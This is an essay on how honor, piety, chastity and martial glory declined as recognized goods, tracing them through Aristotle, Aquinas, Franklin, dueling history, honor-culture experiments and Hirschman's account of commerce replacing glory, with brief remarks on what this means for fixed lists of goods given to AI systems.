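# Goods that lost standing: honor, piety, chastity and martial glory, and what their decline implies for AI objectives

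## What a list of goods is, and how a good can leave one

Greek, Roman and Christian writers counted honor, piety, chastity and martial glory among the marks of a good life. Many people now rank them low, treat them as a matter of taste or think them bad. Honor is a person's claim to respect under a code. His peers recognize the claim, and he can lose it through insult or failure. Piety is the reverence and service that people owe to God or the gods and, in older usage, to their parents and country too. Chastity is sexual conduct within the limits of a moral code, historically marriage or celibacy. Martial glory is lasting fame for excellence in war.

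One way to tell an AI system what to pursue is to give it a fixed list of things to promote, such as knowledge, friendship and pleasure. A designer with the moral opinions of a thirteenth-century theologian would have put the worship of God near the top of that list and virginity some way below it, and a system that followed the list faithfully would still promote both. Such a list can include an item that better moral judgment would remove (a wrongly included good) or leave out something valuable for its own sake (an omitted good). People disagree about whether honor, piety, chastity or martial glory was wrongly included.

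### Goods, virtues and rules

A final good is something people value for its own sake, and an instrumental good is something they value only for what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) explains the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it is good that they get what they need, and that is good perhaps because it pleases them. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing is a final good. A list of goods is a list of these final goods. The standing of a good is the rank and weight that a society or a theory gives it.

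Honor could be a final good, valuable for its own sake, even though it depends heavily on what other people think. According to the encyclopedia, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguished whether a thing has value as an end from whether its value comes from its internal properties or its relations to other things. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan thinks the pen may well be good for its own sake, although everything special about it lies in its history. Honor's value might likewise rest wholly on the regard of others and still go beyond the favors they do for the person honored.

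Alasdair MacIntyre, in *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, calls a means internal to an end when nobody can adequately describe the end without describing the means. On Aristotle's account, the virtues are a means to the good life in this sense, because a good life consists partly in exercising them. A virtue can therefore be a means without being merely instrumental.

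A good is something worth having or bringing about, whereas a virtue is a trait of character. William Frankena's textbook *Ethics* describes virtues as dispositions to act in certain ways, which people acquire at least partly through teaching and practice, or perhaps through grace. A rule is an instruction about what to do. Frankena illustrates the contrast between virtue and rule by quoting the Victorian writer Leslie Stephen, who wanted the moral law to take the form "be this" rather than "do this", so that "hate not" would replace "kill not".

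Rules often depend on goods. In *Value Theory*, Thomas Hurka points out that a duty to promote the good has no content until someone says what the good is. He adds that, on some views, even the prohibition on killing one innocent person to save five rests on the prior value of life. If that is right, when a good loses standing, the duties based on it can lose standing too.

Honor is mainly a good, something a person has and can lose. So is martial glory, though winning it takes the virtue of courage. Chastity is a virtue with rules attached. Piety is both a virtue, as a trait of the pious person, and a good, as a relation to God that believers consider worth having in itself. Many lists of goods have an entry for virtue in general, so chastity can be on a list without being named. If people then stop counting chastity as a virtue, it leaves the list even though the entry doesn't change.

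### The four on old lists

Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that all advice concerns happiness and the things that promote or hinder it, so he gives public speakers a list of its parts. The list includes good birth, friends, wealth, children, a happy old age, several excellences of the body, good luck, virtue, fame and honour. He offers it as an illustration and remarks that almost everybody agrees with the definitions of happiness behind it. The chapter is therefore better evidence of what a Greek audience would accept than of Aristotle's own considered theory.

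Honor in this chapter is the token of a man's fame for doing good, and it consists of concrete things like statues, state burial, grants of land, front seats at civic celebrations and commemoration in verse. War has no heading of its own but comes up under others. A man in his prime is beautiful if he is fit for the exertion of warfare and looks both pleasant and formidable, and courage is one of the two excellences of soul that Aristotle wants in young men. Honor's standing was already disputed, since Aristotle in the *Nicomachean Ethics* attributes the view that happiness is pleasure, wealth or honor to "the many" and says that the wise give a different account.

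Roman writers set piety (*pietas*) beside glory (*gloria*), the renown that men of the governing class sought in public office and above all in war. *Pietas* was broader than the English word "piety" is now. Cicero defined it as the virtue by which people do their duty to their relatives and those who wish their country well.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted Cicero's definition of piety and placed it within a ranking of obligations. In New Advent's *Question 101. Piety*, an English text from his *Summa Theologiae*, he argues that people are indebted to whatever gave them existence and governs them, first to God, then to their parents and country. Religion is the virtue of giving God his due, and piety is the virtue of giving parents and country theirs, though Aquinas allows that "piety" can by extension also mean the worship of God.

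Aquinas, in *Of Religion*, puts religion above every other moral virtue. He reasons that things that serve an end are better the nearer they come to it. All the moral virtues concern things that serve God as their end, and religion comes nearest because its acts aim directly at God's honor. He adds that God is already full of glory and gains nothing from worship, but the human mind reaches its own perfection by submitting to God. A reader who accepts this has a reason to call piety a good for the pious person as well as a virtue.

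Chastity ranked high in the same system, but not first. In *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas treats it among the questions on fortitude and temperance, with virginity as a part of it and lust as the contrary vice. According to a summary of his teaching by the Catholic Treasury Network, virginity ranks above the chastity of wives and widows but below faith, hope, charity, religion and the fortitude of the martyr.

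Five centuries later Benjamin Franklin, the American printer and statesman, listed thirteen virtues for his own use. *The Art of Virtue* describes how he gave each a short precept and marked his daily faults in a little book with a page for every virtue. Chastity is twelfth. Piety, honor and glory are not on the list, and his precept for moderation, "forbear resenting injuries so much as you think they deserve," directly conflicts with a code of honor.

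Franklin still made room for God in his day. His timetable opens with rising, washing and an address to "Powerful Goodness", and his precept for humility is to imitate Jesus and Socrates. He also noticed that the catalogues of virtues he had read varied in length because writers put more or fewer ideas under the same name. Some confined temperance to food and drink, while others extended it to every appetite, including ambition. The absence of a name from a list is therefore weak evidence that the list leaves out that good.

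### How much the lists differ

MacIntyre compares the accounts of the virtues in Homer, Aristotle, the New Testament, Jane Austen and Franklin. Homer's model of human excellence is the warrior, and he counts physical strength as an excellence. When Hector kills the Mycenaean Periphetes in the *Iliad*, Homer praises the dead man for surpassing his father in every virtue, including speed of foot, soldiering and understanding. Strength seems a natural thing to include if the Greek word *arete* is translated as "excellence" rather than "virtue", but MacIntyre argues that Homer's idea of an excellence then still differs from the modern idea of a virtue.

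Aristotle's model of a good man is the Athenian gentleman. Two of the virtues Aristotle considers important, magnanimity and munificence, are unavailable to the poor, and he already treats military courage as an imitation of true courage. The New Testament writers praise faith, hope and love, of which Aristotle knew nothing, and humility, which he seems to have counted as a vice. In their view, slaves can have these virtues but the rich, whom they expect to go to hell, cannot. Austen values constancy above all, and she considers the agreeable manners Aristotle approved of counterfeit unless they come from real affection for people. Franklin adds cleanliness, silence and industry. He also lists chastity, but his maxim for it begins "Rarely use venery but for health or offspring", which, as MacIntyre points out, is not what earlier writers meant by the word.

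One weakness of the comparison is that Franklin wrote out a list, whereas MacIntyre had to assemble Homer's from epic poetry and Austen's from novels. A poem about a siege will be full of fighting men whatever its audience admired in peacetime, so some of the difference between Homer's list and Franklin's comes from the kind of document. Genre does not so easily explain why the New Testament differs from Aristotle on humility, or why Franklin gave chastity a new meaning.

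MacIntyre finds three theories of virtue behind the lists. In Homer, a virtue is a quality that enables someone to do what his social role requires. For Aristotle and the New Testament, it is a quality that leads toward the proper end of human life, natural or supernatural. For Franklin, it is a quality that is useful for success on earth and in heaven. The theory behind a list determines what could remove a virtue from it. A virtue that belongs to the warrior king's role is at risk once there are no warrior kings. Aquinas's ranking of religion would survive that change but not a general loss of belief in God. Franklin's virtues would lose their place if they stopped being useful for success.

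MacIntyre argues that the lists share a core concept of virtue. He starts from practices, his term for complex cooperative activities such as chess, farming or physics. Each practice has its own goods, which people realize only by trying to meet its standards. He then adds accounts of the unity of a single life and of a moral tradition. But he warns that an inherited vocabulary can hide a change of concept, which is related to his wider claim that moral words stay in use after their practices have ended.

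### What modern lists keep

Frankena's *Ethics* has one of the longest modern lists of goods. It includes life, consciousness, health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure, and its last entry is "good reputation, honor, esteem". Frankena collected these as candidates from philosophers who had asked what it is rational to desire for its own sake. Most of those philosophers settled on shorter lists. G. E. Moore stressed certain pleasures, beauty, aesthetic experience, knowledge and personal affection. W. D. Ross dropped beauty, added moral virtue and a just match between happiness and desert, and ranked virtue above knowledge and knowledge above pleasure. Neither list, as Frankena gives it, includes honor.

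Frankena would keep every candidate, provided that only the experience of it counts as good in itself. For him, knowing a truth has final value, but a truth that nobody knows has none. Martial glory fits this condition poorly, because a soldier can enjoy his comrades' esteem while he lives but never experiences the fame that outlasts him, and the point of that fame was that it would last.

Frankena's list has no separate entry for religious goods. He acknowledges that many people rate them highest of all, but he omits them because they presuppose that God exists, a question he leaves to the philosophy of religion. Communion with God, and the love and knowledge of God, would presumably fall under his headings for knowledge and mutual affection. Chastity could be included only under "morally good dispositions or virtues", if it is a virtue.

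Yudkowsky (2016) later copied this list, including honor, into an online reference work for people who study AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Frankena's list conspicuously omits the value that a growing number of people find in wilderness or in animal species, though he might have answered that his existing headings cover it.

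Piety has done better among natural lawyers, who derive moral requirements from basic human goods. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) summarizes the seven goods that the legal philosopher John Finnis recognizes: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Finnis puts quotation marks around "religion" in his heading and means by it a concern with ultimate questions, which is much less than the worship Aquinas had in mind. The *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* attributes a somewhat different list to Finnis, Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle. It includes "harmony with God" and marriage, the institution that once set the limits of chastity. These thinkers start from Aquinas, so their lists show that his tradition is alive but are little evidence of what other philosophers would accept.

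The decline of the four goods was therefore only ever partial. Honor is on Frankena's list and religion is on Finnis's, while martial glory and chastity appear on neither by name. This shifting would not have surprised the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that an end in one context is a means in another and that looking for a timeless list is a mistake.

### Five ways off the list

Demotion is a good's loss of standing, and it takes several forms that are easy to confuse.

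1. The good becomes instrumental: people still want it, but only for what it brings. Franklin's maxim on chastity recommends restraint for the sake of strength, peace of mind and reputation.
2. The good becomes optional: it remains worth having for those who choose it, and nobody thinks worse of those who do not. Piety is optional in a town where one family goes to church on Sunday, the next goes cycling, and neither loses any respect.
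3. Another good absorbs it: the value survives under a broader heading. Frankena does this with the love of God when he files it under mutual affection.
4. The good loses the concept that named it: people no longer have a word that picks it out. MacIntyre finds every English translation of Aristotle's *megalopsuchia*, usually "magnanimity", unsatisfactory.
5. People come to judge the good bad, which is rejection, the strongest form of demotion. Aristotle's *Rhetoric* counts the ownership of numerous slaves as a constituent of wealth, and so of happiness.

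De-moralization happens when people stop judging a kind of conduct morally, so that it counts as neither virtue nor vice. It usually goes with the optional form. Loss of the concept is more of a risk for thick concepts, such as "chaste" and "cruel", which describe and evaluate at once. Speakers who no longer share the approval that "chaste" expresses tend to stop using the word, and then have no short way to say what chaste people were doing.

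A good can leave a list in several of these ways at once, among different people. A list can also gain goods. For example, most ancient Greeks considered the drive to acquire more and more a vice, which they called *pleonexia*, while Franklin, on MacIntyre's reading, considered it part of virtue.

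## Honor: a good that depended on social rank

Aristotle listed honor with wealth and friends among the parts of happiness, as if it were something a man could own. The honor that European gentlemen fought over was less secure, because a man could lose it in an afternoon through someone else's remark and only people of his own class could restore it. Changes in who belonged to that class and who was watching its members probably did more to lower honor's standing than any philosopher's argument.

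### How a claim to honor works

Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who wrote *The Honor Code* (2010), also defines honor as a right to respect under a code, and he told Big Think that having a sense of honor means caring whether one has that right. He calls the people who share a code an "honor world", which can be as small as a regiment, as long as its members care about one another's judgments.

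The anthropologist Julian Pitt-Rivers explained how honor works in a 1968 encyclopedia article, which michaelgheller reposted as *The code of Honour, by Julian Pitt-Rivers*. He describes honor as a feeling, the conduct that shows the feeling and the treatment a person gets in return. In his words, "honor felt becomes honor claimed, and honor claimed becomes honor paid." People show honor to others through titles, bows, precedence or a returned invitation. When they withhold it, the claim fails and the claimant feels shame, but someone who never claimed honor has none to lose.

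His fullest example is the point of honor, a code of conduct that began in the courts of Renaissance Italy, spread through Europe and America, and was enforced in the last resort by the duel. The code applied only between members of the same class, though they could differ in rank within it, so a duke could fight an earl. A gentleman could punish a servant's insolence, but the insolence did not affect his honor, and he gained none by punishing it.

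An affront had to be public, because a man's reputation depends on what other people think of him. It also had to be deliberate, which is why the usual apology was to deny having meant it. The insulted man replied by accusing the other of lying. The code did not treat deception as dishonorable in itself, but Pitt-Rivers explains that a man owed the truth to his superiors and not to his inferiors, so lying to an equal meant treating him as an inferior. Lying could also suggest that the liar was afraid to speak openly. Because the accusation was a counter-insult, the original offender now had to issue the challenge, which let the man he had insulted choose the weapons.

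Both men then had to show that they were ready to fight. Winning or losing did not affect their honor, since the result showed only skill and luck. In a duel, unlike a feud, the offended man could not rightfully resume the quarrel once he had received satisfaction.

The other members of the class judged whether a man had kept his honor, which could be hard to decide. A man who ignored an insult might be a coward, in which case he lost his honor, or he might be showing that the person who had insulted him was beneath his notice, in which case the insulter lost his. Pitt-Rivers thought that the public sympathizes with success and laughs at misfortune, and so did not judge such cases on moral merit. He borrows an observation from Molière, that one would rather be Tartuffe, the hypocrite, than Orgon, the man Tartuffe fools.

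Appiah tries to separate rank from merit by distinguishing two kinds of respect. As Times Literary Supplement (2011) explains in a review of his book, recognition goes to a person because of some fact about him, such as being a police officer, and he either has it or does not. Esteem depends on how well he meets some standard, and it comes in degrees. The Duke of Wellington had the same recognition as every other gentleman, and he also had esteem as a great general. The reviewer doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly, because nobody can acknowledge a man's power without forming some view of whether he deserves it. That seems right about police officers, since Appiah himself says we owe them recognition only if they live up to their professional codes. The objection matters less for duels, which concerned recognition almost entirely, since fighting one could not make Wellington a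 better or worse general.

### Battersea Fields, 1829

Wellington was prime minister when he fought a duel with the Earl of Winchilsea on March 21, 1829. Winchilsea, a leading opponent of lifting the legal burdens on British Catholics, had publicly accused him of dishonesty and refused to apologize. According to Appiah's account, reprinted in VPM's *An Awkward Encounter* (2010), Wellington's doctor hid a pair of pistols behind a hedge. The seconds, Sir Henry Hardinge for the duke and the Earl of Falmouth for Winchilsea, argued heatedly. Hardinge marched out twelve paces, and Wellington objected that his opponent was so near a ditch that he would fall in if hit. The duke fired and missed, perhaps on purpose. Winchilsea then raised his pistol over his head and fired into the air.

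Falmouth then took a written apology out of his pocket. Winchilsea had therefore come ready to admit he was wrong, and Falmouth had thought him wrong all along. But an apology before the shot would have looked like fear. Now that Winchilsea had "received the Duke's fire", Falmouth said, he felt free to make amends. The two sides discussed the wording, and the doctor proposed an amendment. Wellington then touched his hat, said good morning to both earls and got back on his horse.

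David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery who reviewed Appiah's book for The New York Review of Books, writes that if Wellington had killed Winchilsea, the House of Lords would have tried him, and he would at least have had to resign from the cabinet. Dueling was against the common law, canon law and Christian teaching, and Wellington himself disliked it. He fought anyway, evidently because he expected not fighting to do him more harm. Inside Story notes that neither man faced any legal consequences, and Wellington's career was safe.

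### Why British gentlemen stopped

Some people laughed at Wellington's duel in 1829. Cartoonists drew it, and critics thought he had only made himself look ridiculous, according to Times Higher Education's *Unshackling a great notion*. In 1851 Sir William Gregory was willing to duel over the concealed ownership of a horse, and his own second asked whether death was the right penalty for lying about a horse. Appiah concludes that "ridicule at last did more than morality to kill dueling". Ridicule did not deter everyone, however, and one English gentleman killed another in a duel as late as 1852.

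People laughed at duels partly because men of lower rank were now fighting them. Dueling had increased during the Napoleonic Wars, and in the early nineteenth century it was taken up by merchants, lawyers, doctors and entrepreneurs, whom the older aristocracy regarded as base. A duel was supposed to show that both parties were gentlemen. If any successful merchant could fight one, it showed much less, and an aristocrat had less reason to risk his life in one. In Appiah's words, "It was the increasing vulgarity of the duel that finally made its wickedness perspicuous." Meanwhile, a popular press and growing working-class literacy allowed people who had never been part of the gentlemen's honor world to read about their quarrels.

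Army officers were in a harder position than civilians, because their comrades expected them to answer an insult regardless of the law. In 1843 Lieutenant Alexander Munro killed his brother-in-law, Lieutenant-Colonel David Fawcett, in a duel in London. The next year the army amended its Articles of War. It threatened duelists with dismissal, much as before, but also declared that an honorable man could apologize for an insult or accept an apology for one. An officer who declined to fight could now point to the army's definition of honorable conduct.

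In *Honour*, a lecture to the British Academy, Pitt-Rivers (1997) suggests that Queen Victoria's disapproval may have done more to make dueling unfashionable than the philosopher David Hume's complaint, a century earlier, that men risked their lives over some "small indecency".

### Old arguments and a new audience

Appiah thinks Hume's failure is typical. A Barnes & Noble review of his book *The Honor Code* quotes him as denying that new moral arguments won people over. Critics had made a clear case against dueling long before it ended. He thinks what people counted as honorable changed.

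The French record strongly supports the first half of this. Henri II made dueling a crime after 1547, the Council of Trent forbade it, and under Louis XIV a court could send a man to the galleys merely for witnessing a duel. Yet Pitt-Rivers reports that both duels and treatises condemning them increased in France from the middle of the sixteenth century. In 1897 the minister of war dismissed an army officer for suing a man who had slandered him instead of challenging the man to a duel, which was illegal.

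The second half is harder to establish, because the appeal to honor was also old. Enlightenment critics had already argued that refusing a challenge takes more courage than accepting one. After the Battersea duel, some people said that Wellington should have treated Winchilsea with contempt, but a gentleman had always been able to ignore an insult if his peers agreed that its author was beneath him. Gentlemen therefore had honorable grounds for refusing a duel long before most of them did so. By the 1840s, the people whose opinion mattered to a gentleman seem to have become willing to accept those grounds.

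Davis makes a related objection in The New York Review of Books. He accepts that changes in social class helped end the duel, but he does not see why this makes moral argument irrelevant, since the old moral and legal arguments could have gained practical force once their audience grew. He also complains that Appiah does not explain where the new kind of honor came from or whether it lasted. New Humanist adds that the campaign against dueling was part of a wider attack on aristocracy, and that religious arguments were central for both sides.

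France is also a problem for the idea that dueling died out because it became vulgar. The French had done far more than the British to bring down their aristocracy, yet French politicians and writers took up dueling with enthusiasm. Georges Clemenceau, later prime minister, fought many duels in the last thirty years of the nineteenth century and, by Pitt-Rivers's account, provoked nearly all of them. In the 1930s the playwright Henri Bernstein could still challenge the administrator of the Comédie-Française for dropping his plays. Bernstein wounded him in the forearm, and both men enjoyed the newspaper coverage. Dueling spread beyond the nobility in both countries but died out much sooner in Britain. The British army and court had turned against it by the 1840s, whereas French authorities usually left duelists alone if nobody died. That may explain why it lasted longer in France, though two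 countries are too few to settle the question.

Appiah tells similar stories about Chinese footbinding and British slavery, but Davis's objections are stronger there. Footbinding partly fits Appiah's account. Chinese governments had banned it without success as early as the seventeenth century, yet it later collapsed within a generation. In one conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of women with bound feet fell from 94 percent in 1899 to zero in 1919. The reformer Kang Youwei appealed to national honor, writing to the emperor in 1898 that nothing else made the Chinese such objects of ridicule. But he also argued that bound mothers had weaker children and that China could not risk this while competing with other nations, and Davis considers these arguments both new and important. People had accepted slavery for millennia with hardly any protest, and large numbers of Britons first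 met the case against it in the late eighteenth century, so the claim that the arguments were old fits slavery poorly, although it fits dueling well.

### Berger's explanation

The sociologist Peter Berger offered a more general account of the decline in his essay "On the Obsolescence of the Concept of Honor" (1970). He compared honor to chastity because anyone who complains of losing either can expect amusement rather than sympathy. *Teaching Honor and Dignity* quotes a passage in which he describes honor as an expression of status that unites social equals and separates them from their inferiors. Dignity, by contrast, "always relates to the intrinsic humanity divested of all socially imposed roles or norms".

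Berger expects honor to fade as people stop identifying with their roles. People who keep one station for life discover who they are by filling it, so an insult to the station is an insult to them. Modern people move between jobs, towns and classes, and come to regard a role as something they put on over their real self. An insult to the role then does them no serious harm, but treatment that denies the real self still can. So they lose interest in defending their honor and, because everyone has such a self, begin to claim rights that belong to all human beings.

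The law in English-speaking countries fits this account. Pitt-Rivers noted in 1968 that courts there generally required proof of material damage before acting on an affront, while in southern Europe honor was still a legal concept that could excuse otherwise punishable conduct. Dueling fits too, since its code depended on distinguishing gentlemen from everyone else.

Some Christians accept Berger's history but regret the outcome. Tabletalk's *Honor Lost Altogether* (2019) complains that dignity, unlike honor, requires no virtues. A murderer does keep his dignity however he behaves, and a man who can lose his honor has a reason to behave well. But dignity places obligations on everyone who deals with the murderer, including his jailers, whereas honor gave a servant no comparable claim on a gentleman.

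Appiah rejects Berger's contrast. On his definition, dignity might be honor in an honor world that includes everybody and whose code gives all human beings a right to respect. This keeps the word "honor" but gives up most of what Pitt-Rivers described. If nobody can forfeit the right, people don't need to challenge one another or answer challenges, and no one gains distinction by having the right.

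Much of honor's decline is absorption into honesty, fame and dignity, all of which still rank high. The Puritans tried to equate honor with conscience, and in commerce it came to mean financial reliability, as when a bank "honors" a check. Public distinction is now open to people whom the old code would have excluded. Acting was once a dishonorable occupation, but Pitt-Rivers observed that by 1968 the British sovereign's Honours List included people from the theater, jockeys and football players.

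### Where people still answer insults

Pitt-Rivers was less ready than Berger to call honor obsolete. He agreed that the vocabulary of honor sounded archaic in modern English but thought its principles were universal. He expected the code of honor to return wherever people question or ignore the law. His examples include aristocracies, open frontiers, schoolboys, street corners and the Mafia.

Pitt-Rivers's fieldwork in an Andalusian town around 1950 had shown him that honor does not require high rank. *From Hospitality to Grace* (2017), a posthumous collection of his work, describes an agricultural expert nicknamed Manuel "el Conde" (the Count), who would admit that he had little money but say that his honor was worth more than a fortune. Ordinary townspeople judged one another by a shared standard, under which a man's honor depended partly on the sexual conduct of the women in his family.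 They enforced it by ridiculing offenders with damaging nicknames, rude songs at Carnival and, in the worst cases, a crowd outside the house with cowbells and horns.

People the town already considered shameless escaped that last punishment, since they had no honor left to lose. The local upper class also escaped it, because its members did not belong to the community of ordinary people or answer to its standards. Honor in the town, as among English gentlemen, depended on belonging to a group of rough equals, but in the town that group could be poor.

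In his British Academy lecture, Pitt-Rivers makes the same point with a story from London. A clumsy passenger boarding a bus treads on the foot of a barrow-boy, a street trader with a cart. The boy says nothing, but when he gets off he kicks the passenger sharply on the shins. An anecdote cannot show how common such behavior is, but psychologists have tried to produce similar behavior in a laboratory.

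A "culture of honor" is one in which a man must answer insults to keep his standing. In a "dignity culture", people think of their worth as their own, and a stranger's insult affects it less. The American South is the standard example of an honor culture, and the North of a dignity culture. Homicide rates are far higher in the South and West than in the North, but many things other than honor could cause that. Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues therefore ran three experiments, published in 1996 as *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*. Their subjects were white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. A confederate bumped into a student and called him an "asshole". The control group went through the same procedure without the insult.

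In the first experiment, the students reported their emotions and then completed words, rated faces and finished stories so the researchers could look for hostile thoughts. In the second, the researchers measured cortisol, which rises with stress, and testosterone, which they took as a sign of readiness for aggression. Cortisol rose by 79 percent in southerners who were insulted and 42 percent in those who were not. For northerners, the figures were 33 percent with the insult and 39 percent without. Testosterone also rose more in the insulted southerners.

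In the third experiment, each student unknowingly played a game of chicken with a second, very large confederate, who walked toward them down a narrow hallway and did not give way. Southerners who had not been insulted stepped aside at about nine feet, and insulted southerners at about three. The insult made little difference to northerners. Uninsulted southerners were the most polite group, which makes it unlikely that southerners are simply more aggressive. They seem to treat an insult as a special kind of event, and they were more likely than northerners to think that it had damaged their reputation as men.

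The experiments were small, each with fewer than two hundred participants, and the results are thirty years old. Southerners who choose a university in Michigan may also differ from those who stay home. Still, the students had no dueling code and no fixed station in life, so Berger's account gives little reason to expect them to react this way. The results better support Pitt-Rivers's view that the principles of honor outlast its vocabulary. But they are weak evidence that southerners rank honor high among the goods of life, because a man's stress hormones can rise at an insult even if he wishes they wouldn't.

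### Sommers and Krause

The philosopher Tamler Sommers thinks that honor has largely left the West and that westerners are worse off without it. In *Why Honor Matters*, he argues that dignity is too abstract to move people. Because nobody has to earn dignity, he says, it gives people little reason to be brave, to stand by their group or to take responsibility for what its members do. The Fortnightly Review (2018) compares him with the anthropologist Akbar Ahmed, who wrote of a "post-honor world" and blamed many present conflicts on the loss of honor.

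Sommers particularly objects to criminal justice because the state takes over the victim's quarrel and leaves him as a witness to it. Pitt-Rivers had listed similar reasons why men of honor avoided the courts. A lawsuit puts a man's honor in other people's hands, takes time, costs money, publicizes the insult, and ends by offering him payment for something he does not think has a price. Sommers favors restorative justice, not a return to dueling. In restorative justice, victims confront offenders and help decide what they must do to make amends. He also wants communities to contain the violence that honor can lead to.

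The duel was itself an attempt at containment. It worked fairly well, since it ended quarrels that might have become feuds, but it still killed people over trifles. Sommers also needs an answer for the people an honor group excludes. Appiah observes that white people's sense of honor depended on the total dishonoring of the black people they enslaved, a point Davis calls crucial in The New York Review of Books. A defender can reply that the fault lay in that code, not in honor itself, and that a group can widen its membership. But the wider the membership, the closer honor gets to the dignity that Sommers finds too weak to motivate anyone.

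Sharon Krause, a political theorist, defends honor on narrower grounds in *Liberalism with Honor*. She thinks free societies need people who will resist abuses of power at great personal risk, and that neither self-interest nor benevolence reliably motivates people to do so. People who could not live with themselves if they broke their own code sometimes take that risk. She borrows an example from Montesquieu, the Viscount of Orte, a sixteenth-century governor who refused a royal order to massacre French Protestants because he considered it dishonorable. She finds the same motive in democratic reformers such as Frederick Douglass and Martin Luther King Jr., whose principles were universal and who had no aristocratic rank to protect.

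Her examples show that honor can serve justice. But the code that led Orte to disobey his king also led his class to fight duels, and slaveholders in the American South were notoriously quick to take offense over their honor. Krause can answer that liberal principles should determine what the code requires, while honor should supply only the courage to act on it. But then justice determines which codes deserve support, and honor is valuable for the resistance it makes possible. This supports honor as an instrumental good but leaves open whether anyone should still want it for its own sake.

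## Martial glory: a good displaced by commerce and by the cost of war

Achilles, the best of the Greek fighters in the *Iliad*, wants glory for its own sake. In the ninth book he says that his mother, the goddess Thetis, has told him he will either die at Troy and be famous forever or sail home and live a long life without fame. He threatens to sail but stays, and he returns to the fighting after Hector kills his friend Patroclus, though by then he wants revenge more than fame.

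This kind of glory doesn't require a good cause. Achilles says early in the *Iliad* that the Trojans never harmed him or stole his cattle. Sarpedon, a prince on the Trojan side, sees lasting fame as a partial remedy for death. He tells a friend that if the two of them could escape the war and live forever, he would not fight in the front rank. Since they will die anyway, they may as well go and win glory, or let someone else win it from them. Homer's audience also heard the opposite view from the ghost of Achilles, who says in the *Odyssey* that he would rather be alive as a poor man's hired hand than rule over all the dead.

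The Roman Senate could vote a victorious general a triumph, a ceremony in which he rode through the city in a chariot to the temple of Jupiter, with his captives and plunder ahead of him and his soldiers behind. The Roman writer Valerius Maximus reports a rule that, to qualify, the general's army must have killed at least five thousand enemies in one battle. *Delineating Peace and War* contrasts the Greek emphasis on individual heroism with the Roman martial virtues, which were meant to serve the state. But rivalry between commanders who had won glory helped to destroy the republic, and after 19 BC only emperors and members of their families celebrated triumphs.

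### The demolition of the hero

Christian writers had never been comfortable with the pursuit of glory. Augustine counted the love of praise as a vice, though he conceded that it had restrained worse vices in the Romans. The economist Albert Hirschman argues in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) that the heroic ideal nevertheless kept its prestige until the seventeenth century, when several writers discredited the hero's motives. Hirschman calls this the demolition of the hero.

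In *Leviathan* (1651), published just after the English civil wars, Thomas Hobbes names glory as one of three principal causes of quarrel, along with competition and distrust. He says that people who seek glory fight for reputation, and so they fight over trifles such as a word, a smile or a different opinion. The passions that incline people to peace, he writes, are the fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of getting one by working for it.

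Blaise Pascal thought that people are dissatisfied with their own lives and want to live another, imaginary life in the minds of others. We would gladly be cowards, he wrote, if that would get us a reputation for courage. He noticed that people who write against glory want the glory of having written well, and he didn't exempt himself. The Duke of La Rochefoucauld, who had been seriously wounded as a soldier, observed that celebrated bravery often comes from the love of glory, the fear of shame, the wish for money or comfort, or a desire to bring other people down.

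An argument of this kind has a gap, because something wanted out of vanity can still be worth having. A vain scholar's discoveries are still knowledge. But glory is more vulnerable to this argument than knowledge is, because it consists of other people's admiration, and people admire a brave act less once they believe the man did it to be admired. If enough readers accepted what Pascal wrote about soldiers, there was less glory for soldiers to win.

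None of the three was speaking for merchants. Hirschman insisted on this because their attack on heroes could easily be read as propaganda for a rising middle class. They had no new ideal to put in the hero's place, and Hirschman thought that historians had still not fully explained why the heroic ideal lost its standing so suddenly.

### Gain as a calmer motive

People worried about how to govern found a replacement for martial glory in the desire for gain. Few of them still expected reason or religion to control the passions of princes, so they looked for one passion that could restrain the others. Moralists had long condemned the desire for gain as avarice, but it was steady, and it made a person's behavior predictable to rulers and neighbors.

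In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that the natural effect of commerce is to bring peace, because two nations that trade come to depend on each other. He also described how commerce restrained kings. In his account, medieval rulers robbed Jewish merchants whenever they needed money, and the merchants then invented the bill of exchange, a written order to pay that let them move their wealth abroad without leaving a trace. A king who seized property now drove it out of the country, so it was in his interest to behave better than his passions urged.

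Adam Smith told a similar story about the nobility in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A feudal lord with a large income from his land had little to buy with it, so he fed hundreds of retainers, who fought for him. When merchants began to offer him luxuries such as diamond buckles, he spent the money on himself and dismissed the men. Smith thought that people everywhere in commercial life were motivated by the desire to better their condition, which he called "calm and dispassionate".

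Smith thought the exchange involved some loss. He believed that commercial work made people timid, and he wrote that a coward lacks an essential part of a man's character. He thought governments should try to keep cowardice from spreading, as they would a disfiguring disease, even if the people's courage were of no use for defense. He therefore gave courage in war some value of its own. Hirschman had doubts too. According to *Homo Politicus* (2016), an essay on his book, he thought it overly optimistic to expect the pursuit of gain to replace the pursuit of glory and so prevent bloody wars.

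### Conquest as an anachronism

In 1814, as Napoleon's empire was collapsing, the French political writer Benjamin Constant argued in *On the Spirit of Conquest and Usurpation in Respect of European Civilisation* that Europeans had outgrown martial glory. A government that pushed them into wars of conquest would be committing "a gross and deadly anachronism". He thought the motives that had once carried men through danger and exhaustion no longer existed. His contemporaries, he wrote, measured everything by its usefulness, met enthusiasm with irony and would not be satisfied for long with "sterile glory". A government that wanted conquests would therefore have to appeal to the love of pleasure and offer its soldiers pillage instead of triumph. Constant dreaded an army with no other motive. Glory had apparently done some good, since soldiers who want to be admired have a reason not to pillage.

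Constant added an economic argument in *The Liberty of the Ancients Compared with that of the Moderns* (1819). He said that a successful ancient war paid for itself in slaves, tribute and land, whereas a successful modern war always costs more than it is worth. He also thought soldiers' habits threatened freedom at home. In a passage reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Benjamin Constant on the dangers to liberty posed by the military spirit*, he warned that long wars release into society a mass of men whose outlook clashes with civil life and respect for rights.

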